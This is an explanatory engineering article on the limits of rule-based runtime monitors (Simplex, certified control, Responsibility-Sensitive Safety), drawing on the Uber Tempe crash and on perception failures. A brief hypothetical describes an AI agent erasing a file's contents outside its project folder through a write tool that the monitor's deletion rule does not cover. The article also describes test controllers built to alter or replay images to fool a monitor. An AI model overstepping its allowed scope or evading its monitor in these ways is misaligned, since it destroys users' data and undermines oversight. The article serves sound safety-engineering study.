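# Limits of rule-based runtime monitors for AI systems: unreliable sensors and hazards without a rule

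## What a rule-based runtime monitor does and what its guarantee assumes

A runtime monitor is a separate component that checks a running system's behaviour against written rules and can block or replace an action that breaks one. Engineers build such monitors into aircraft, cars and robots, and increasingly put them around AI systems whose behaviour nobody can fully predict from the design. Other names for the idea include run time assurance, safety filter, guard, shield and guardrail. Computer scientists also use "monitor" in a narrower sense. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) describes a component that follows a running system step by step and returns one of three verdicts: the system satisfies the rule, it violates the rule, or the observations so far do not settle the matter. The third verdict is common because a monitor usually observes only part of what the system does. A monitor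 that protects people or data needs a few more parts so that it can also change what happens next.

The *controller* is the AI system that chooses the actions. A *rule* is a condition written in advance, for example that the gap to the car ahead must exceed the braking distance. The monitor evaluates its rules on *signals*, such as a distance reading or the arguments of a command that a program is about to run. In physical systems, many signals come from *perception*, the processing that turns raw sensor data into statements about the world such as "pedestrian, 12 metres ahead". A *switch* between the controller and whatever carries out its actions lets the controller's action through while the rules hold. When a rule fails, the switch substitutes the *fallback*, such as braking or refusing the command. The monitor is meant to deal with *hazards*, situations that can lead to harm unless something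 intervenes.

### One cycle on the road and one in a file system

For example, a car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h) behind another travelling at 20 m/s, and both can brake at 6 m/s². The controller proposes to accelerate at 2 m/s². A monitor that runs ten times a second reads three signals (the car's own speed, the other car's speed and the gap between them). It then calculates what would happen if the car carried out the command for one cycle and the car ahead immediately braked as hard as it could.

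A car at speed *v* with braking deceleration *b* needs a distance of *v*²/(2*b*) to stop. If the following car accelerates for a tenth of a second, it covers 2.5 metres and reaches 25.2 m/s. It then needs another 52.9 metres to stop, for a total of 55.4 metres. The car ahead needs 33.3 metres, so the command is safe only if the gap is at least 22.1 metres. The switch allows the command if the gap is 30 metres but applies the brakes if it is 20 metres. A 20-metre gap still leaves enough room to stop safely, because braking at once requires only 18.8 metres. A tenth of a second later, the monitor repeats the calculation with new signals.

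Suppose an AI agent that tidies up a software project by calling tools is about to delete a file. It issues a call with the name of the deletion tool and the file's path, and the monitor intercepts the call before it runs. The monitor's rule allows deletions only inside the project folder. Because a path can contain links that lead elsewhere, the monitor resolves it to a real location and checks whether that location is inside the folder. If it isn't, the monitor blocks the call and returns an error to the agent. The monitor doesn't have to allow for stopping distance, because nothing moves while it computes, and the fallback of leaving the file in place does little harm.

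### Why engineers add a checker

The alternative is to show that the controller itself is safe, but testing alone cannot do this at the levels of safety that matter. Commercial aircraft must have no more than about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, point out that after *n* hours of testing without a failure, and with no other information, the chance of another *n* hours without one is roughly even. A billion hours of testing would take around 115,000 years, or more than a century with a thousand copies running in parallel. Aircraft pass certification anyway because their engineers understand the critical software almost completely and can argue from that understanding. Bloomfield and Rushby consider this infeasible for machine-learned components.

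Formal proof faces a different obstacle because it needs a statement to prove. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) observe in *Certified Control* that developers use machine learning for perception precisely because nobody can write a short statement of the right output for every input. Better proof tools would not remove that difficulty.

Checking one proposed action is often far easier than proving that the system proposing it is always right. Lui Sha, who developed the best-known monitor design, gives a software example in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (2008). He pairs a fast sorting program that is too complicated to verify with a slow, verified one. A small verified component lets the fast program rearrange the items but never add, change or remove any, then checks in one pass that the output is in order. A timer limits how long the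 fast program may take. If the output is wrong or late, the slow program does the sorting. The result is correct whatever the fast program does, and would be even if a person sorting by hand took its place.

In the physical world, a monitor often cannot tell whether a command is correct. Sha's answer is to allow any command that leaves the system recoverable, and the car monitor above computes whether a command does so.

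The parts that must work correctly for the safety guarantee to hold make up the *trusted base*, and a monitor is appealing because it can make this base much smaller. Jackson and colleagues built an obstacle monitor for a model car in 32 lines of code and proved it correct by hand, while the controller functions it checked came to 2,162 lines. This comparison somewhat overstates the monitor's advantage, because all but 98 of the controller's lines belonged to general-purpose libraries, and the design was unusual in having the controller give the monitor evidence to check. It still seems right that a monitor can be smaller than the controller it checks, and a large neural network in the controller would widen the gap. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) stress in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* that developers can also change the controller without verifying the monitor again.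 They warn, however, that developers still need some confidence in the controller even when they use a monitor.

### The Simplex architecture

Sha's Simplex architecture is the general form of this design. It has an unverified high-performance controller, a simpler verified safety controller, and a decision module that chooses between them. The safety controller is the fallback, and the decision module contains both the monitor's rules and the switch.

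The monitor's guarantee depends on two sets of states. The *safe region* contains the states that satisfy all the safety constraints right now. The *recovery region* is a smaller set inside it. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines the recovery region as a set of states from which the safety controller keeps every future state in that set. Hobbs and colleagues illustrate the difference with a car two feet from a wall and heading for it at 100 miles an hour. The car has not hit anything, so it is in the safe region, but it cannot brake in time. If *d* is the distance to the wall, *v* the car's speed and *b* its maximum braking deceleration, the safe region is *d* ≥ 0, and the recovery region adds the condition *v*² ≤ 2*bd*.

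The boundary of the recovery region gives the *switching condition*. In practice, engineers set the condition slightly inside that boundary, because the decision module acts only once per cycle and the state can change between actions. A common margin is the state's maximum rate of change multiplied by the cycle length. Designers must also specify when the high-performance controller regains control. If it does so as soon as the state is safe again, the system may switch rapidly between the two controllers, so some designs keep the fallback in control until a separate release condition is met.

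The recovery region for a car and a wall takes one line of algebra, but for most real machines it is hard to compute, so engineers settle for an estimate. An estimate that is too large is dangerous, and one that is too small makes the decision module switch early and lose performance. Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce this loss in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*. They certified pieces of the region in advance and had a mobile robot assemble the relevant ones as its conditions changed. Their Simplex design shielded a controller that had learned to follow paths by imitation. The decision module took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 at worst, under a tenth of the control period, so computing time does not limit the method, at least on a robot like this one.

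The usual early example is the Boeing 777. According to Sha, it has a sophisticated normal controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within limits that the secondary one can handle. Jackson and colleagues repeat the example. But Gregg Bartley of Boeing writes in *Boeing B-777* (2001) that the flight computers enter Secondary mode automatically when equipment or data failures prevent them from supporting Normal mode, for instance after losing all air data. A Simplex switch instead reacts when the aircraft's state nears a boundary. The same flight computers also issue the commands in both modes, and Secondary mode lacks the functions that discourage the pilot from stalling or banking too steeply. The 777 is therefore a better example of a simple controller backing up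 a complex one than of a monitor enforcing a rule.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision system is a better example, although its "controller" is a human pilot. The system continually projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre, and if that path plus a buffer meets the terrain, it rolls the wings level and pulls up. Hobbs and colleagues report that in May 2016 it saved a student pilot who had passed out in a turn over Arizona, recovering the jet less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

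### The guarantee and its three conditions

Hobbs and colleagues state the ideal in strong terms: a monitor of this kind keeps the whole system safe for all time, whichever controller it supervises. That is a theorem about a model. They add that the guarantee lapses where the real system departs significantly from the model. For someone who has to rely on a monitor, the guarantee reads better as a conditional. The monitor averts the harm if

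- at least one rule applies to the hazard,
- the signals that the rule uses are true and arrive in time, and
- the fallback works from the state the system is in.

All three assume that the monitor runs. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) notes that the original Simplex design protects only against faults in the complex controller. If a fault in the shared operating system crashes the decision module or the safety controller, the design no longer protects the system. Sha therefore asks designers to verify that faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple parts, and that the simple parts always run on time.

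Something as ordinary as ice on the road violates the condition on the fallback. If both cars in the example can brake at only 2 m/s², braking at once requires a gap of 56 metres, and a monitor still set for 6 m/s² will intervene far too late.

A monitor with no bugs in its code can still fail if its input is false. Suppose the rule requires a gap of 22.1 metres and the true gap is 15, but perception reports 30. The monitor finds the rule satisfied, and the switch passes the command to accelerate. As Bloomfield and Rushby write, "it does no good to run safety checks against a faulty model". They cite the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Its sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software kept changing its classification among vehicle, bicycle, other and unknown, and so never established where she was heading. A monitor therefore could not have applied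 a rule about pedestrians' paths. When the controller and the monitor rely on the same perception, a single cause, such as fog, can disable both, which engineers call a *common-cause failure*.

Suppose the file-deleting agent uses its writing tool to erase the contents of the file outside the project folder instead of deleting the file. The monitor's only rule concerns deletions, so the data are lost even though every signal is accurate and the refusal mechanism is ready. A hazard that no rule covers is an *unspecified hazard*. One partial remedy is *novelty detection*, which flags inputs that differ from those the system was built or trained on, without needing a rule for the particular danger.

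The two kinds of failure can be hard to tell apart. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) attached a monitor to a pedestrian detector in a driving simulator. Their rule required any object classified as a pedestrian within 30 metres to keep a confidence score above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames. In 100 deliberately difficult runs, the detector failed 31 times without any internal sign of trouble, and the monitor caught 29 of those failures. In the other two, the detector had confidently labelled the pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. Yang and Wang call this a gap in the specification and propose a new rule that a true pedestrian must never be labelled "statue". But a monitor on the road has only the detector's label, which was wrong in these two cases. Unless the monitor also gets an independent signal of which objects are pedestrians, the new rule works only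 in the simulator.

### Coverage, missed hazards and false alarms

*Rule coverage* is the share of hazardous situations, by frequency, to which at least one rule applies. *Monitor coverage* is the share that the monitor detects and averts. Both figures are meaningful only for a stated *operating domain*, which is the roads, weather, speeds and other conditions in which the system may run. A car whose only rule concerns the vehicle ahead has no rule coverage for a vehicle coming from the side. Automatic emergency braking in current cars has a similar limitation. Bloomfield and Rushby cite tests by the American Automobile Association in which it helped somewhat against rear-end collisions and not at all against sideways collisions at intersections. Fog and ice also prevent the monitor from averting some of the rear-end collisions that the rule covers, so monitor coverage is normally lower than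 rule coverage. Yang and Wang's 29 out of 31 measures neither kind of coverage, because they chose scenarios for difficulty rather than frequency and counted detections rather than averted collisions.

A monitor can also raise a *false alarm*, which is an intervention when the controller's action was safe. A *missed hazard* is a dangerous situation that the monitor fails to avert, for whatever reason. Moving the switching condition outwards gives fewer false alarms but more missed hazards, and Jackson and colleagues argue that keeping both low requires perception too complex to verify. The right balance depends on how much harm or disruption an intervention causes. Hobbs and colleagues contrast lift doors, for which an occasional unnecessary reopening is acceptable, with the F-16 system, whose designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions. The designers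 had pilots fly at the ground and start the recovery themselves at the last moment they found comfortable, then used those flights to decide that the system should act only when less than 1.5 seconds remain. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off.

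## Choosing where the monitor gets its information

A false reading can make a monitor fail even if its code is correct, so the designer has to find out what could make each reading false. The designer works backwards from the rule, writing down the computation that produces each signal and the inputs to that computation, then tracing each input in the same way until only sensors, stored data and clocks remain. The table below does this for the rule "do not hit an obstacle ahead", which compares the distance to the obstacle with the distance the car needs to stop. LiDAR is a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses.

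| Signal or assumption | Sensors | Computations | Map | Clock |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest obstacle in the car's path | LiDAR, radar or camera | Separating obstacles from the road surface; deciding which are in the path | Lane positions | Time of the scan |
| The obstacle's speed | Radar, or successive LiDAR scans | Matching the same object across scans | None | Interval between scans |
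| The car's own speed | Wheel sensors | Converting wheel turns to speed, with an assumed tyre size | None | Interval between wheel pulses |
| The braking the car can achieve | Often none | A fixed value for an assumed road surface | Road gradient | Delay between command and braking |

The clock appears in every row. If a LiDAR scan is 0.4 seconds old and the car is doing 25 m/s towards a stationary obstacle, the true gap is 10 metres shorter than the scan shows. The last row often has no sensor, which is why a monitor set for dry roads gets no warning of ice. The map column also depends on a sensor, because a car must locate itself on a map before it can use one. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018 located itself mainly with its single LiDAR unit, which also helped to detect obstacles.

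Rewriting the rule can shorten the table. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) argues that to avoid an obstacle, a car needs to know the obstacle's distance and which line on the road the car must not cross, but not what the obstacle is. If the rule covers anything solid instead of only pedestrians, the trusted base doesn't have to include the software that recognises pedestrians.

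Tracing the controller's dependencies as well as the monitor's shows where one fault could cause errors in both. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) draws the dependencies as a graph whose arrows show where faults can travel. If an arrow leads from a function to the controller's obstacle detector, a monitor that guards against errors in that detector must not use the function's output.

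### Reusing the controller's perception

In the simplest design, the monitor reads the same list of objects that the controller uses. This list is usually the best perception data in the vehicle, so the monitor can be precise about when to step in. But every neural network that helps produce the list becomes part of the trusted base, and the monitor can't detect an obstacle that the list omits.

Uber's car had no separate monitor. Its emergency-braking logic was part of the controller and used the controller's perception, so the crash shows how perception errors would affect a monitor that relied on the same source. The pedestrian was wheeling a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. Each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it kept predicting that she would stay still or travel along the next lane. It placed her fully in the car's path only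 1.2 seconds before impact, 4.4 seconds after the radar first detected her.

By then, avoiding her required harder braking than Uber's settings allowed. Uber had capped automatic braking at 7 m/s², although the police calculated that the car could manage about 9 m/s² on that road. Uber also let braking build up by only 5 m/s² each second, so reaching the cap took 1.4 seconds.

The car did not brake even that much, because Uber had programmed a one-second delay called "action suppression". During that second, the software did not brake while it verified the hazard and looked for another path, or until the human operator took over. Uber told the NTSB that it was worried about false alarms, which could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres unnecessarily. The operator got no alert when the delay began. When the delay ended, 0.2 seconds before impact, the software still could not avoid the collision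 within its limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard only to make a collision less severe. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on a phone, took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

A rough calculation shows how much these choices affected the impact speed. When the suppression began, the car was doing 43 mph with about 22 metres to go. Steady braking at 7 m/s² from that moment would have brought the impact speed below 20 mph. Braking from the same moment with the limit on build-up still in force would have brought it down only to about 35 mph. Removing the one-second delay alone would therefore have achieved little.

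Perception had already used up most of the available time. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when it reclassifies the object, and to brake as hard as its settings allow even when it cannot avoid a crash. Uber told investigators that the revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the original impact (Fortune, 2019).

The car also had a factory-fitted Volvo emergency-braking system, with its own radar and camera processing, which was off whenever Uber's system was driving. Both companies considered the systems incompatible, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module could not prioritize between commands from two sources. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three.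 Those results are probably optimistic, since the simulation assumed ideal sensors and the car was travelling at about the highest speed (43 mph) at which the system could respond to pedestrians.

### Giving the monitor its own sensing

Volvo's system is an example of a checker with simpler perception of its own. Jackson and colleagues at first found this design attractive for autonomous cars, then decided that it could not guarantee safety. They want a monitor to be

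- *verifiable*, meaning simple enough to prove correct or to test exhaustively,
- *tolerant*, meaning that it intervenes only when the proposed action is a safety risk, and
- *sensitive*, meaning that it keeps the vehicle safe across a wide range of typical conditions.

They argue that a monitor with simplified perception cannot be verifiable, sensitive and tolerant at once. A monitor can have any two of these properties. One that never lets the car move is verifiable and sensitive, and one that never intervenes is verifiable and tolerant. A monitor with the car's full perception can be sensitive and tolerant, but nobody can verify it.

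Their main example is snow, which reflects LiDAR pulses. Suppose the monitor brakes when at least 10 per cent of the LiDAR points lie within some critical distance. A motorcycle that accounts for 6 per cent of the points won't trigger it, so the car hits the motorcycle. Heavy snow that accounts for 15 per cent will trigger it on an empty road. Raising the threshold to 90 per cent gets rid of nearly all the false alarms, but the monitor then ignores even a lorry that fills half the view. (Jackson and colleagues say that the 90 per cent threshold would cause false alarms in snow. Under the rule as they state it, the opposite holds, because a higher threshold makes interventions rarer.)

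No threshold on the number of points can work in this example, because the snow returns more points than the motorcycle does. Software can tell them apart because snowflakes give scattered points and a motorcycle gives a cluster, but it has to examine each point's neighbours. Jackson and colleagues expect such code to make the monitor too complex to verify.

This is an argument from examples, and someone could refute it by building a monitor with all three properties. Perception Simplex, the 2022 design by Bansal and colleagues, comes fairly close. Its monitor runs an existing LiDAR algorithm that separates obstacles from the ground by looking for a sharp change of angle between successive points. Because this is plain geometry, Bansal and colleagues could derive how tall an obstacle must be for the algorithm to be certain to detect it at a given distance. The detection distance in turn gives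 a maximum safe speed. If the system takes *L* seconds to react and the car brakes at *b*, the distance it needs to stop from speed *v* is

*D* = *vL* + *v*²/(2*b*),

and solving for *v* gives

*v* = √(*b*²*L*² + 2*bD*) − *bL*.

In their simulator, *b* was 7.5 m/s² and *L* was 0.01 seconds. For an obstacle 0.75 metres high, the limit was 17.7 m/s (64 km/h), which gives a stopping distance of about 21 metres, although the LiDAR had a range of 100 metres. When the car started below this limit and the controller's obstacle detector failed, the outcomes matched those of a car that braked from the first moment. Bansal and colleagues also ran the algorithm on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public driving data, with 7,565 obstacles that posed a collision risk. An automatic comparison flagged 163 possible misses. The researchers inspected these by hand and attributed 153 to inaccurate labels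 and ten to the algorithm splitting one vehicle in two, which left no real misses.

Perception Simplex is thus verifiable and, in good conditions, sensitive. But Bansal and colleagues estimate that haze cuts LiDAR range tenfold and dense fog a hundredfold. In haze, a 100-metre sensor would reach 10 metres, and the formula would allow a speed of about 12 m/s. In dense fog, the sensor would reach one metre and the guarantee would no longer hold, because the algorithm needs at least one reflection from the ground in front of the obstacle, and the simulated car's lowest beam met the ground 3.9 metres away. The guarantee also covers only obstacles that are stationary or moving away, which excludes a pedestrian crossing the road.

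Tolerance is an even weaker point, because the proof does not cover the parts of the algorithm that reduce false alarms. In 2026 Bansal and colleagues simulated a car whose controller failed to detect an obstacle in the next lane. The car could have driven past safely, but with a Perception Simplex monitor it finished the route in only one run out of ten. When they gave the monitor the controller's lane-detection output, the car finished seven out of ten. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both versions of the monitor stopped the car every time, while the unmonitored car always crashed. So Perception Simplex does not refute the argument of Jackson and colleagues, and the improved version is more tolerant because it relies on a neural network.

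### Checking evidence that the controller supplies

The remedy that Jackson and colleagues propose is *certified control*. It relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding one. In proof-carrying code, an older technique, a program comes with a proof of its own safety that the computer checks before running it. In certified control, the controller supplies evidence for each action it proposes:

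1. The sensor unit signs its readings cryptographically, so that the monitor can detect any later change. A timestamp prevents the controller from passing off old readings as new.
2. The controller interprets the readings with whatever software it likes, and selects some that support its proposed action. It puts these in a *certificate*, together with the action and any interpretation the monitor needs, such as the position of the lane lines.
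3. The monitor checks the signatures and timestamps. It then checks whether the readings justify the action, using criteria that the designers fixed in advance.
4. If the certificate passes, the monitor forwards the action to the brakes, steering and throttle. If it fails or does not arrive in time, the monitor sends the fallback.

The evidence for driving straight ahead is a set of LiDAR points. A reflection from 40 metres away shows that nothing blocked the beam over that distance. The monitor checks that every point in the certificate is at least the stopping distance away, that the points span the lane from side to side and from top to bottom, and that no gap between neighbouring points is too large.

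Suppose that points in a row are 8 centimetres apart and the largest permitted gap is 20 centimetres. If the controller leaves out one point because it came from a snowflake, the gap is 16 centimetres and the certificate passes. If the controller wrongly leaves out five neighbouring points that came from a fallen branch, the gap is 48 centimetres and the certificate fails. The controller can therefore filter out snow, but it cannot hide an obstacle much larger than the permitted gap. The general proof works the same way. Any obstacle wider than the largest horizontal gap and taller than the largest vertical gap must cover at least one point in the certificate. If the obstacle were within the stopping distance, that point would be too, and the monitor would reject the certificate.

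The complicated snow filter is now in the controller, outside the trusted base, which kept the monitor at 32 lines. However, a bug that prevents the controller from assembling a good certificate will stop the car on a clear road. Tolerance, meaning the avoidance of needless interventions, therefore depends on the controller's perception, even though safety no longer does. Jackson and colleagues accept this but admit that it becomes a problem when the intervention is itself risky.

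In a preliminary case study, the researchers used a one-tenth-scale remote-controlled car with a real LiDAR unit and dropped confetti in front of it to imitate snow. The monitor accepted certificates that omitted the confetti when the way ahead was clear. The researchers then made the controller wrongly filter out plastic cables, which stood in for fallen branches, and the monitor rejected the certificates. These demonstrations don't show how often the monitor would err on a real road.

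The implementation assumed that the car was always at top speed, because the car could not measure its speed accurately enough. It did not sign the LiDAR points, although a timing test suggested that signing and verifying 100 of them would take only 1.4 milliseconds with a shared secret key. The proof does not cover tall, thin poles or slanting objects, and the monitor cannot distinguish a paper bag from a falling rock of the same size.

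The researchers did build signing and timestamps into a second system, which checked lane lines in camera images. They wrote four malicious controllers for it, including one that altered images and one that replayed old ones, and the monitor detected all four attacks. The monitor accepted images up to 0.8 seconds old, and a car at 25 m/s travels 20 metres in that time. In separate tests on recorded drives, the lane checks sometimes failed because the paint had faded or other cars hid it.

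*Certified Perception for Autonomous Cars*, a later paper by Guajardo, Bryan and colleagues, extends the idea with a certificate that groups LiDAR points into objects and gives each object a velocity. The monitor checks, among other things, that the points in a group are close together and move consistently, and that no object is within stopping distance. In a simulation based on the Tempe crash, the monitor detected that the bicycle was too close for the car's speed and would have braked. The distance check does not use the object's class, so the switching labels would not have affected it. In the real crash, it might still have triggered late. The pedestrian was partly in the car's path 1.5 seconds before impact, about 28 metres away, which is roughly the distance the car needed to stop when braking at 7 m/s². The checks also do not account for sensor noise or missing points.

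Roßbach and Leuschel (2023), in *Certified Control for Train Sign Classification*, applied the design to railway shunting signs. The "stop" sign and two signs that permit a train to pass all contain two semicircles and differ mainly in their angle. A neural network finds and classifies the signs, and the monitor uses ordinary image processing to check that each contains two similar shapes at the correct angle. On 28,283 generated images, the monitor cut the smallest network's false detections from 4,597 to 2, but the share of real signs the system found also fell, from 58 to 50 per cent. Roßbach and Leuschel had not yet verified the monitor's code.

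Their monitor doesn't catch signs that the network misses, because a missed sign produces no certificate. The car stops if a LiDAR certificate is missing, but the train continues if the network misses a stop sign. Certified control therefore works best where the system needs positive evidence to proceed. *Planning to Stop* (2026) describes such a system, in which a robot's stopping motion is proposed and checked separately. Its guarantee holds for the real robot only if the controller executes the certified motion as specified.

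### Signed readings can still be false

Certified control takes the controller's perception out of the trusted base, but Jackson and colleagues stress that the sensors and actuators stay in it. A signature shows which unit produced a reading and that nobody has altered it since. If a faulty LiDAR unit measures 30 metres when the obstacle is 15 metres away, it signs the 30-metre reading and the monitor accepts it. The monitor needs another source of information to catch such a fault.

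A working sensor can also mislead the monitor. The LiDAR certificate assumes that a distant reflection means a clear path, but a laser beam can pass through glass and return from whatever is behind it. Bansal and colleagues list transparent, highly reflective and highly absorbent surfaces as exceptions to their guarantee. An absorbent surface returns no points, so it should leave a gap that fails the density check. However, the certificate that Guajardo and colleagues describe counts sky and anything else out of range as points at infinite distance. Unless the sensor can distinguish an absorbent surface from open sky, the monitor could treat that surface as clear space.

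### Common-cause failure

A monitor helps only if it works when the controller fails. Suppose the monitor and the controller each miss one hazard in 1,000. If their misses were independent, both would miss the same hazard one time in a million. Now suppose all the misses happen in fog, which accounts for 1 per cent of hazards, and each misses one in ten of those. Each still misses one hazard in 1,000 overall, but both miss 1 per cent of the hazards in fog, or one hazard in 10,000 overall. That is a hundred times as often as in the independent case, even though neither influences the other and their misses within the fog are independent.

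Different types of sensors can still fail from a common cause. Fog degrades both cameras and LiDAR, even though they work on different principles. The two may also share a power supply, a clock, a map or a mounting that a minor collision can knock out of alignment. Radar copes better with fog, but the two radar systems in the Tempe car were likely to misinterpret each other's signals.

Two perception systems can also fail together because they share a design assumption. The NTSB found that Uber's design did not account for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. A second perception system built to the same specification could have the same gap, even if it used different sensors.

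Even a careful dependency graph can miss a shared cause of failure. Bansal and colleagues call lane detection and obstacle detection independent because neither uses the other's output, but both use the same camera and LiDAR data, so a damaged sensor could corrupt both. They rule this out by assuming that sensors never fail, and they also assumed correct lane detection in their experiments.

They do calculate what happens when the lane detector and the obstacle detector fail together. Let *f*₁ be the chance that the lane fault makes the car's planning fail, *f*₂ the chance that the obstacle fault does so, and *f*₃ the chance that the lane fault also corrupts the monitor. Without a monitor, the chance of failure is *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂. With a monitor that uses only its own sensing, it is *f*₁, and with one that also uses the lane detector, it is *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃. If *f*₁,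 *f*₂ and *f*₃ are all one half, the chances of failure are 75, 50 and 62.5 per cent. In this example, the monitor that also uses the lane detector gives half as much protection as the other, in exchange for fewer false alarms.

Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, recommend that designers use diverse components but never assume that their failures are independent. Comparing the monitor's dependency table with the controller's shows which listed causes of failure they share. Bloomfield and colleagues advise using experimental data wherever possible to find out how often the two fail together.

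## Allowing for measurement error in a rule

Even a working sensor gives slightly inaccurate readings, and a monitor that treats them as exact will sometimes allow an action that actually breaks the rule. (Missing, late or wholly false signals are a separate problem.) The usual remedy for small errors is to add a margin to the rule, with its size based on how strongly each error affects the rule.

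The safe following distance in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (RSS) is a good rule to try this on. RSS is a set of mathematical driving rules that researchers at Mobileye, Intel's driver-assistance company, published in 2017, and engineers still build on it.

### The RSS following distance

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, describes each RSS rule as a pair. One half is a condition that a computer can check from present values. The other is a "proper response" that keeps the car safe if it begins while the condition holds. In a runtime monitor, these are the rule and the fallback. For following another car, the condition is that the gap leaves enough room to stop if the lead car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the proper response is to brake. The calculation uses these quantities:

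- *v* is the car's own speed, and *w* is the lead car's speed.
- *ρ* is the response time, from the moment the lead car starts braking to the moment the car itself does.
- *a* is the highest acceleration the car might have during the response time.
- *b* is the braking that the car is sure to manage after that.
- *B* is the hardest braking the lead car might manage.

In the worst case, the lead car brakes at *B* immediately while the car behind accelerates at *a* for the whole response time. The car behind covers *vρ* + ½*aρ*² in that time and reaches a speed of *v* + *aρ*. It then needs another (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) to stop. The lead car moves forward by *w*²/(2*B*) before it stops, which gives the car behind that much extra road. The gap must therefore exceed

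*D* = *vρ* + ½*aρ*² + (*v* + *aρ*)²/(2*b*) − *w*²/(2*B*),

or zero if this comes out negative. A monitor that runs ten times a second and gives both cars the same braking is a special case, with a response time of one cycle.

The formula compares only the places where the two cars stop, so a proof must also rule out a collision before they stop. Hasuo's proof does this by assuming that *b* is smaller than *B*. The gap is then smallest either at the start or when the car behind stops, so the proof only needs to check those two moments.

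Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) found in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that the formula can give too short a distance when the car behind can brake harder than the lead car. Suppose the car behind is travelling at 25 m/s and can brake at 8 m/s², while the lead car is travelling at 20 m/s and can brake at only 4 m/s². If the car behind accelerates at 2 m/s² during a response time of 0.5 seconds, the formula gives 5 metres. The car behind is faster for the first 2.5 seconds and gains 11.25 metres before the speeds match, so with a 5-metre gap it would hit the lead car while both were still moving. Koopman and colleagues add a second formula for such cases, and the monitor should use the larger result.

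### What each error costs

Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², own braking of 4 m/s² and lead braking of 8 m/s². The required distance is

10 + 0.25 + 55.125 − 25 = 40.375,

or about 40.4 metres. The table shows how much more room the car really needs if one of these inputs is wrong. The monitor goes on asking for 40.4 metres, so the last column is the distance that the error hides.

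| Error | Distance really needed | Hidden distance |
|---|---|---|
| The lead car is doing 19 m/s, not 20 | 42.8 m | 2.4 m |
| The response takes 0.6 s, not 0.5 | 43.5 m | 3.2 m |
| The lead car can brake at 10 m/s², not 8 | 45.4 m | 5.0 m |
| The car itself is doing 21 m/s, not 20 | 46.3 m | 5.9 m |
| The car itself can brake at only 3 m/s², not 4 | 58.8 m | 18.4 m |

The last error causes the monitor to miss a larger shortfall in distance than the other four together. An error in the lead car's speed would have as large an effect only if the car were doing about 10 m/s while the sensor reported 20. A wrong assumption about the road can therefore matter more than sensor noise. It is also harder to notice, because a fixed braking figure doesn't scatter the way noisy readings do.

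Errors in speed and distance are fairly easy to allow for, because each is dangerous in only one direction. The monitor assumes the highest speed the car itself might have, the lowest speed the lead car might have and the shortest possible gap. If both speeds could be off by 1 m/s and the gap by half a metre, the car needs a measured gap of about 49.2 metres instead of 40.4. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (Weast, 2020) describes this as adding distance in case the sensors are slightly off.

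The response time can also change during a journey. *Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (Dehler, Thakur and Buchholz, 2026) considers a car that sends its route planning to a remote server over a wireless link, which lengthens the response. The system checks the gap against the RSS distance for the longer response time. If the gap is shorter than that distance but still long enough for the car to switch back to its own computer and respond, the system prepares the car's own planner. If the gap is too short even for that, the system switches back at once and triggers the proper response.

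The hardest parameter to measure is the lead car's braking, which depends on its tyres, its brakes and its driver. Weast argues against using a worst-case value, because a car that allowed for a race car's brakes would have to keep extremely long following distances. Under the formula, the increase appears more modest. At 20 m/s, the formula subtracts 25 metres for the lead car's stopping distance, so assuming that the lead car could stop instantly would lengthen the gap by only that amount, to 65.4 metres. That is a long gap in city traffic, but the following car would need nearly as much if its own braking fell to 3 m/s².

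### Friction, slopes and bends

On a flat, straight road, tyre grip limits a car's braking to *μg*, where *μ* is the friction coefficient between tyres and road and *g* is 9.81 m/s². Groß, Adler and colleagues (2022), in *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception*, use coefficients of 0.8 for dry asphalt, 0.64 for wet asphalt, 0.41 for snow or wet leaves and 0.14 for sheet ice or aquaplaning. These allow braking of up to about 7.8, 6.3, 4.0 and 1.4 m/s² respectively.

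The braking of 4 m/s² in the example can thus mean two things. Hasuo defines *b* as the hardest comfortable braking, in which case a car on dry asphalt can brake much harder. Koopman and colleagues define it as the least braking the car is capable of, in which case a car on snow can brake no harder than 4 m/s².

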